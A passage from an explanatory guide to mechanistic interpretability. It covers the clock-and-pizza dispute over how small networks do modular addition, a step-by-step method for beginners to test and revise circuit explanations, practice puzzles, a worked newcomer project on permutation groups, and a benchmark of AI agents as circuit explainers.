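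| Network | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, adds the embeddings | Over 99% by two patterns | Disc |
| Model A (pizza) | Over 99% by two patterns | Disc |
| Model B (clock) | Over 99% by two patterns | Disc |
| Plain, joins the embeddings | About 25% by each of four patterns | Torus |

These percentages also show how closely the phases match. Suppose that the differences between $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are centred on zero and that the neurons are otherwise equally strong and evenly spread. The top two patterns then explain a share of

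$$\frac{1+\text{average of }\cos(\phi_L-\phi_R)}{2}$$

A share of 99% means the phases typically differ by about 11 degrees. If the phases are unrelated, the share is 50%, or 25% for each of the four patterns, as in the network that joins the embeddings.

### Hundreds of training runs

To check that the two released networks were not special cases, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more. Their appendix gives 703 networks of each of the four designs. For every neuron, they recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated it most. If the two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line $a=b$. They then compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions:

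| Designs compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Fixed attention and learned attention | 0.034 |
| Adding and fixed attention | 0.097 |
| Adding and learned attention | 0.124 |
| Learned attention and joining | 0.172 |
| Fixed attention and joining | 0.199 |
| Adding and joining | 0.289 |

The two transformer designs were the most alike. The difference between them was still statistically significant, so the distributions are close but not identical.

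The team also used a program to classify shapes in networks with one, two or three layers, with 100 seeds for each. The program counts connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. In the first layer, the two transformer designs and the adding network mostly had discs, while the joining network had a torus. Later layers had circles or discs. The team checked some of the discs in the logits by hand and found that each was a ring with a hole too small for the program to detect.

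They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

### The assumptions behind the disc and the torus

The theorem applies only to simple neurons, so it is evidence against the clock only because the neurons in trained networks fit the simple formula.

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a network with only one ReLU neuron can fail to converge to a single frequency, with a positive probability over its random starting weights. In a larger, two-layer network, Memana and colleagues found only one frequency in each neuron after training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found traces of second frequencies in narrow networks, but these faded as the networks got wider.

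The theorem also assumes that the left and right phases have the same distribution and vary continuously. It gives a disc only if the phases match exactly. In a trained network they match only approximately, so the true shape is a torus squashed almost flat.

Modular addition doesn't require matching phases either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases, a ReLU layer with independent phases can add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. The discs therefore reflect how these designs combine the embeddings, not a requirement of the task.

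The claim about clocks has an exception. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention carry a term in $a+b$ in addition to the simple waves. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear step. In a more moderate conference abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both designs contain pizza neurons in the first layer and clock terms in later layers and the logits.

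### What counts as the same method

Models A and B are the same by some standards and different by others:

| What one compares | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Same: several frequencies narrow down the answer |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | Nearly the same: a disc |
| Right answer's logit | Different: depends strongly on $a-b$ only in Model A |
| Accuracy with only one circle | Different: depends on $a-b$ only in Model A |

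Sharing an overall strategy makes networks similar only in a weak sense, because almost any network with periodic neurons at several frequencies would qualify. The shape is more informative, but many different networks can still have the same one. The four patterns of the torus are just the two embedded inputs, and the disc is a flattened torus, so a network has one of these shapes whenever its first layer receives only weighted sums of the embeddings. Finding that this is true of Model B is still substantial, since Zhong and colleagues thought its attention layer multiplied the embeddings.

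The difference between the two models' logits remains unexplained. If the neurons receive a disc, the ReLU step should produce the pizza formula, including its dependence on $a-b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the logits of clock networks do depend on $a-b$, and they found that the neurons in Model B are most active when $a$ and $b$ are close. But a distance irrelevance of 0.85 means that $a-b$ accounts for at most 28% of the variance in Model B's right-answer logits, compared with at most 97% for Model A. The few neurons with a term in $a+b$ might be responsible. Removing that term from Model B's neurons and measuring distance irrelevance again would test this.

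The original measures also separate the fixed-attention networks from the learned-attention networks better than the team's summary suggests. On gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between these two populations was 0.775, compared with 1.347 between the adding and joining networks. The team labels 0.775 a very strong difference in its table but describes the distance as small in the accompanying text. In the same appendix, the team concludes from these measures that both transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with its claim in the main text that the transformers' first layers contain the vector-addition disc.

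On balance, the evidence is strong that learned attention does little of the multiplication. Zhong's explanation of Model B was probably wrong about that step, but the observation that the two networks behave differently still holds. Networks seem to fall along a range, differing in how closely their phases match and how much their attention layers contribute, with ReLU neurons performing most of the nonlinear computation in all of them.

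Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and other researchers still use their categories. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes the clock and the pizza as two algorithms and also mentions the Chinese Remainder account. Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to check networks trained to add modulo 31. Every network scored at least 0.97, and they concluded that none used the pizza method. But their networks join the inputs end to end, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that this design scores high because its phases don't match. A high score is good evidence against the pizza method, but it doesn't show that a network multiplies its embeddings before the first layer of neurons.

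### How the second team made progress

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their 703 networks per design with different settings from Zhong's, including smaller batches, more of the data and much weaker weight decay. If they had studied only these networks, the different training could have explained the disagreement. They needed the released weights to rule this out, which they did by finding a disc in Model B itself.

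Zhong and colleagues also helped by defining their measures precisely enough for others to recompute. The original team estimated gradient symmetricity from 100 random combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, while the later team used all of them, about 205,000. The later team also applied both measures to the adding and joining networks, which scored at nearly opposite extremes even though neither has any attention. This exposed a mistake in how Zhong and colleagues had interpreted the measures. They were right that a clock has asymmetric gradients, but simple neurons with different left and right phases also produce them, so asymmetric gradients don't imply a clock.

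Finally, the later team switched to analyzing whole groups of neurons. A single simple neuron looks much the same in every design, as one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. Only a group shows whether the phases match from neuron to neuron, and so whether the layer contains a disc or a torus. Zhong and colleagues had compared Models A and B mainly by their embeddings and logits, which come before and after the disputed step.

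## How a beginner can check and correct an explanation

Both disputes began with explanations that fitted their own evidence well. The problems showed up when someone added a control, tried a rival account or looked at neurons in groups. A beginner can plan for this from the start, in roughly this order:

1. Pick a network with a published solution, and put the solution aside.
2. Write down the explanation, its predictions and at least one rival before testing anything.
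3. Try out every measuring tool on a solved case.
4. Test each step of the explanation separately.
5. Study the inputs on which the explanation does worst.
6. Revise the explanation.
7. Retest the revised version on networks from new seeds.

### The steps on a solved network

The one-layer transformer that finds the largest of four numbers is a good place to start, because Gross and colleagues published an explanation of how it works and checked that explanation on 151 seeds. In their account, the attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

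Suppose a beginner who hasn't read the solution looks at attention patterns and reaches the same idea, that the head attends to the largest number and the network copies it. A rival explanation is that the output weights pick out the largest number present, however much attention it gets. Both explanations predict the right answer on every list. To separate them, the beginner can force the head to attend equally to all four numbers in the list 60, 20, 20, 20. If the network just copies whatever the head attends to, the answer should be 20, because the three 20s together outweigh the 60, whereas under the rival explanation it should still be 60. The beginner should write down "20" before running the test, since almost any explanation is consistent with "the answer gets worse".

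The explanation also predicts which lists are hard. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up, so in the list 60, 59, 59, 59, the share that goes to the 60 is

$$\frac{3.4}{3.4+1+1+1}\approx53\%$$

In the list 60, 20, 20, 20, the 60 gets nearly all of it. Mistakes should therefore be concentrated in lists with several numbers just below the largest. If the model does worst on other kinds of lists, the explanation is incomplete.

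The measuring tools need testing first, because a script with a bug can give plausible results. A quick check is to generate random activations, add a known pattern and see whether the script finds it, then remove the pattern and see whether it reports nothing. Running the script on a network whose mechanism is already known is a better check, because real activations are messier than random ones.

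Testing the claim about attention separately from the claim about copying saves work later. Either one can fail on its own, and a beginner who knows which one failed can keep the other.

A beginner can find the input lists an explanation handles worst by sorting them all by the gap between the logits it predicts and the network's actual logits. This reveals problems even on lists the network gets right. It helps to compare the 20 worst lists with 20 random ones, because a feature that all 20 of the worst share means little if 19 of the random ones have it too.

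Each time a beginner revises an explanation and tests it again, it has another chance to pass by luck. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong versions will pass. The beginner should set some seeds aside until the explanation is final. If it is right, larger numbers should still get more attention on those seeds and the head should still copy, but the factor of 3.4 can change.

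### Networks to practise on

The best-known practice series comes from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects five of its challenges. Each solution usually came out with the next challenge.

Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, took up the format in 2026. According to its *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026), each puzzle comes with a starter notebook, trained weights and the training code. The April puzzle was *Max of List* (2026), and the May puzzle was *Count Unique Tokens* (2026). The series then paused for the summer, with a new puzzle planned for September. Submissions for both puzzles have closed, but beginners can still use them for practice.

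| Series | Task | Network |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA, August 2023 | Find the first character that has appeared only once so far | 2 attention layers, 3 heads each |
| ARENA, September 2023 | Add two numbers | 2 layers |
| ARENA, October 2023 | Sort a list | 1 attention layer, 2 heads |
| ARENA, November 2023 | Tell whether a running total is positive, negative or zero | 1 attention head, 1 layer of neurons |
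| ARENA, January 2024 | Tell how far a cipher has shifted the alphabet | 2 attention layers, 2 heads each |
| Bau Lab, April 2026 | Find the largest number in a list | 1 attention layer for 0–9, 2 for 0–99 |
| Bau Lab, May 2026 | Count the different letters in a list of ten | 2 attention layers, 4 heads each |

The easier version of the April puzzle is a good second exercise because it is similar to the network that Gross and colleagues explained. With the training code, a beginner can also train networks from new seeds, which the weights alone don't allow.

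Outside these series, the first of three networks in *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* is a weekend project for someone who already knows the basic tools. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle for which Jane Street, a trading firm, released every weight of a network. The network outputs 0 for almost all inputs, so trying only random inputs reveals almost nothing. ARC's AlgZoo networks are better left for later, since most have no full solution to compare with.

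### What a solution has to show

A solution to an ARENA challenge should describe a mechanism and give evidence for it. The mechanism should cover which positions each attention head attends to, what it copies from them and anything else the network relies on. The evidence can come from attention plots, targeted ablations or swapped activations. For the sorting network in McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge* (2023), a solution should also include inputs that cause wrong outputs and explain how and why they work.

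The sorting network shows why apparent failures are worth investigating. Each number in the sorted half of the sequence usually attends to the next larger number in the original list, and the network outputs that number. But when three numbers $x<y<z$ are close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$. A solver who looked only at attention would predict $z$, but the network correctly outputs $y$.

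The best solution that month worked out the reason. Attending to a number raises its own logit, but also slightly raises the logits of numbers just below it and lowers those just above it. With made-up values, suppose that full attention to a number adds 1 to its own logit, adds 0.4 to the next one down and takes 0.4 from the next one up. If $x$ gives 45% of its attention to $y$ and 55% to $z$, the scores are

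$$y:\ 0.45+0.4\times0.55=0.67\qquad z:\ 0.55-0.4\times0.45=0.37$$

and $y$ wins despite getting less attention.

A solution can also contain guesses if it labels them. McDougall's solution to the addition challenge found that the network decides whether to carry by using a ranking of the digits:

$$0>9>1>8>2>7>3>6>4>5$$

Whichever digit in a column ranks higher determines whether there is a carry. A 0 means no carry, a 9 means a carry unless the other digit is 0, a 1 means no carry unless the other digit is 9, and so on. For 8 + 2, the 8 ranks higher and means a carry. For 8 + 1, the 1 ranks higher and means no carry. The rule gives the right result for all 100 pairs of digits, which anyone can check without running the network. Showing that the network follows the rule requires separate evidence, which comes from the attention patterns. The solution also suggested that the network combines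 digits on a circle using trigonometric identities, but *Mech Interp Challenge* states that there was no time to verify this.

Bau Lab asks for a clean notebook that explains the algorithm step by step, with labelled plots, and recommends keeping rough exploration in a separate notebook. This makes the work much easier to check, although a tidy notebook can still contain a wrong explanation.

One published solution to the May puzzle, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, contains several tests worth copying. It claims that the network splits the ten letters into four groups, each of which has its own attention head in the second layer:

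| Letters | What the second-layer head does |
|---|---|
| b | Attends to b if it is there, which adds one to the count |
| f | Attends to f if it is there, which adds one to the count |
| a, d, g, h | Reads a record of which of the four have appeared |
| c, e, i, j | Attends less to the start marker for each one present, which raises the count |

The solver ablated each head on inputs with and without that head's letters. When the letters were present, accuracy fell to 0%, and the predicted count dropped by roughly the number of different letters in that group. When they were absent, accuracy stayed at 100%. This supports the claim about what each head counts.

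Another test concerned the second-layer head for a, d, g and h. According to the explanation, first-layer heads pass on which of these letters have appeared, so later positions hold a fuller record. Accuracy was 100% when the solver forced the second-layer head to read the last position with a letter other than b or f, but 0.2% when it had to read the first such position.

Anyone repeating the ablations should take the average from inputs without the head's letters, because it then stands for "none of these letters".

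The next step would be to train networks with new seeds. The task treats all ten letters alike, so only the random choices in training can explain why b has a head to itself. An explanation that covers networks from other seeds could claim that some letters get their own heads while others share one, but it can't single out b. The released training code makes that claim easy to test.

### A first project and its corrections

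*Irreducible representations versus cosets* (Stefanou, 2026) addresses the dispute over how networks multiply permutations. Stefanou was a newcomer with a background in pure mathematics, and the project is useful as an example of method, not as evidence about the dispute. Stefanou posted a later version, described as a first mechanistic interpretability project, on an online forum. The moderators rejected it, saying they get many machine-learning projects that don't explain why they matter.

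Stefanou's design was good. Much of the original evidence for the representation account consisted of correlations with traces, so he compared two tasks that measurements based on traces can't distinguish. One task used the dihedral group of 104 rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The other used a dicyclic group, which also has 104 members but multiplies differently, and whose irreducible representations have exactly the same traces. If a network behaves differently on the two groups, traces can't be the reason.

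Before studying these groups, Stefanou ran the measurements on addition modulo 113, which has a published solution. "Energy" here means the share of the embedding's squared weights that belong to a frequency:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy in the top three frequencies | 94% |
| Increase in loss from removing one of the three | 9.0 to 17.4 |
| Largest increase from removing any of the other 53 | 0.047 |
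| Accuracy with only the three frequencies | 97.4% |

(Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73.) Two separate measurements picked out the same three frequencies, as the circle explanation predicts.

Stefanou had also predicted that the circle formula would explain more than 90% of the variance in the logits. This was reasonable, since Nanda and colleagues had got 95% on their network, but the formula explained about 55%.

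Stefanou traced much of the shortfall to the output weights. The formula requires them to give equal weight to two products, one of cosines and one of sines. If the weights are $A$ and $B$ instead, the result is

$$A\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+B\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$
$$=\tfrac{A+B}{2}\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac{A-B}{2}\cos(w(a+b+c))$$

The last term vanishes only if $A=B$. The network had leftover terms of this kind, along with more complicated ones from the ReLU neurons, all built from the same three frequencies. But 98.3% of the variance in the logits depended only on the sum $a+b$ and the candidate answer. So the network was adding, but it weighted the parts of its final comparison unequally.

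Stefanou knew from this calibration that a network could use representations and still fit the textbook formula badly. Otherwise, a fit of 55% on the disputed groups could have looked like evidence against the representation account.

The project also had a good control for probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe could often identify which coset the product belonged to with 100% accuracy. Stefanou compared it with a probe that used only the representations the network had learned, and the second probe reached 100% wherever the first did, so the coset result added nothing. The control had to leave out the other representations because all the representations of a group together can reproduce any function on it, so including them would have made every coset result look redundant.

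Other parts needed correction. Stefanou measured how much better full matrices explained the logits than traces alone did, and compared the two groups:

| Networks per group | Dihedral | Dicyclic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| 105 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.0019 |

In the earlier version, Stefanou called the absence of a significant difference "a real null, not an underpowered one". In the later version, Stefanou found a significant difference. If the difference and spread in the larger sample are about right, a comparison with 27 networks per group has only about a 37% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A beginner can do this calculation before training any networks. The difference was in the opposite direction to the one Stefanou predicted, and Stefanou reported it as unexplained.

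Counting directions at the planning stage would have shown that one planned ablation was impossible. The plan was to remove the information about representations that didn't also identify a coset, then see whether the network still worked. The network passed information between layers in lists of 64 numbers, which have room for only 64 independent directions. The probes could use up to 89 directions to identify cosets, and in practice these filled all 64, so there was nothing separate left to remove. In a network four times as wide, they took up 96 of 256 directions, which would make the test possible.

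The most serious correction is to the main result, that the dicyclic group is harder to learn than the dihedral group. Networks trained on the dicyclic group generalised on 112 of 138 seeds, compared with 129 for the dihedral group, and took nearly twice as long. But at four times the width, the two groups took about the same time. Stefanou cautioned that this comparison used only four seeds per group. Still, the main result may have more to do with narrow networks than with the two groups. It would have been better to do some of the 276 single-width runs at other widths.

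### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A formula fits well, but ablating the part is harmless | The network doesn't use the quantity, or a backup replaces it | Ablate likely backups too, then swap in values from other inputs |
| The explanation works on only one seed | It describes accidents of that run, such as which letter has its own head | Restate it without those details and try new seeds |
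| A hand-built network beats the trained one | The trained network uses another method, or the same one with interference | Compare mistakes and intermediate values |
| A probe succeeds on random labels | It has enough freedom to memorise | Test it on unseen inputs, with fewer activations or more examples |
| The fit is far below the prediction | The formula is too ideal, or the script has a bug | Run the script on a solved case, then see whether the remainder has a few large terms or many small ones |
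| Almost any ablation ruins the network | The replacement values put it in abnormal states | Try another replacement value and random parts of the same size |
| Accuracy matches, but the mistakes don't | The explanation covers only the common cases | Sort inputs by disagreement |
| Two explanations pass every test | They are the same method relabelled, or no test separates them | Find an intervention for which they predict different results |
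| Two groups of networks show no difference | There are too few seeds | Calculate how large a difference the test could detect |

Building a better network by hand can be confusing because it feels like proof of understanding. In the November ARENA challenge, the network classifies a running total as positive, negative or zero. Its attention head averages the numbers so far by attending to them equally. The average is enough to classify the total because the two always have the same sign. According to McDougall's solution, the neurons sharpen the result when the average is close to zero. Without them, the network usually outputs "zero" in those cases.

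In *How a Transformer Computes the Cumulative Sum Sign*, Wilhelm removed the neurons, rewired the rest of the network and kept 100% accuracy. Wilhelm also designed a circuit with 38 weights and no neurons that had a lower loss than the trained network. McDougall hadn't expected the neurons to be dispensable. But both accounts can be right, because the trained network may use its neurons even though the task doesn't require them.

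Testing a linear probe on random labels shows whether it could score well regardless of what the labels mean. A probe that reads 64 activations can perfectly separate almost any set of 65 inputs, however they are labelled. If a beginner trains and tests it on the same 65 inputs, a score of 100% is not evidence for the explanation. The random labels also need to have the same group sizes as the real ones, because uneven groups make a high score easier to get.

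### Getting corrected by other people

The author of an explanation is badly placed to find its weak points, so it helps to make the work easy for others to attack. That means releasing:

- the weights of every network in the study, including those the explanation doesn't fit
- the training code, with the seeds and settings
- the code for each test, in a form that runs from start to finish
- the predictions from before the tests, including the wrong ones

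Released weights were what let the second team in the clock and pizza dispute test the original claim directly.

The write-up should also name a result that would change the author's mind, such as "I would give up this explanation if the network still answered 60 under equal attention." That gives a critic a specific test to run, unlike "More work is needed." Stefanou's rejected post suggests also adding a sentence or two near the top about what depends on the answer.

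A second look can improve even a confirmed or widely read solution. Stephen Casper published two networks and challenged others to work out each network's mechanism and the rule used to label its training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* presents a confirmed solution for the first network, which classified images. Its authors submitted an early version at the end of a hackathon, then added interventions and causal scrubbing and released a notebook that reproduces every result.

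For the second network, a transformer, the team's follow-up post explained how the network assigned labels but didn't recover the intended rule, which the team argued the network had never learned. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, another solver wrote that they had at first thought this solution missed some things and might be mostly wrong. After further discussion, the solver still suspected that it was partly wrong but found this harder to defend. Readers could compare the two analyses of the same weights, which is much more useful to them than a general doubt about the first.

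A beginner who disagrees with a published explanation should write to its authors before publishing the objection. The most useful message contains one network, one input or intervention, the result the explanation seems to predict, and the actual result. The beginner should also ask whether the authors agree that their explanation predicts the first result, because authors often know of an assumption that they left out of the paper.

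### AI models as checkers

A beginner without an expert to ask can ask an AI model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 84 small transformers with known mechanisms from InterpBench. For example, one transformer tracks the share of x's, and the AI should discover that a layer of neurons marks each x and an attention head averages the marks.

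The AI received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, it inspected the activations, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code for an intervention to test it, and decided whether the result supported the hypothesis. If not, it tried again. It then gave every part one of five role labels and a description, and described the task of the whole circuit. Two AI judges scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. They also checked a sample of the scores against human ratings and found substantial agreement.

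| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role-label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 parts have the same label. A program that always gave that label would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are a better guide to whether a model understood a part, and they are much lower. Stronger models have come out since, so current results are probably better.

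The more lasting finding may be that the stronger models failed more often at testing hypotheses than at forming them. Their hypotheses were usually sensible given what they observed, but the testing suffered from incomplete plans, broken code or hypotheses they never settled. Checking an explanation depends on these testing skills. The AI also had an easier job than a beginner does, because it didn't have to find the circuit.

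Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 parts of the circuit that Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the ordinary way, uses to add three numbers. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Khan and colleagues think such agents could help stress-test existing explanations and look for missed mechanisms. They also mention another 2026 project in which agents check published findings against the underlying code and data.

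*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that giving AI agents current specialised interpretability tools, such as models that answer questions about another network's activations, has not clearly helped them.

For now, AI models are more useful for finding flaws in an explanation than for confirming it. A beginner can ask one for a rival explanation, a test that would distinguish the two, or an input on which the explanation fails. If the model suggests the list 60, 59, 59, 59, the beginner can run the network on it to check, so the model's reliability hardly matters. There is no equally simple way to check the model's approval of an explanation. However, the beginner can test whether that approval is informative by submitting several deliberately wrong explanations along with the real one, without saying which is which. If the model approves them all, its approval is not evidence that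 the real one is correct.

Practice networks with published solutions pose another problem, because the model's training data may have included the solution. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI circuit for this reason. A beginner can avoid this problem by training a network from a new seed and asking the model about details that differ from run to run, such as which letters share an attention head.
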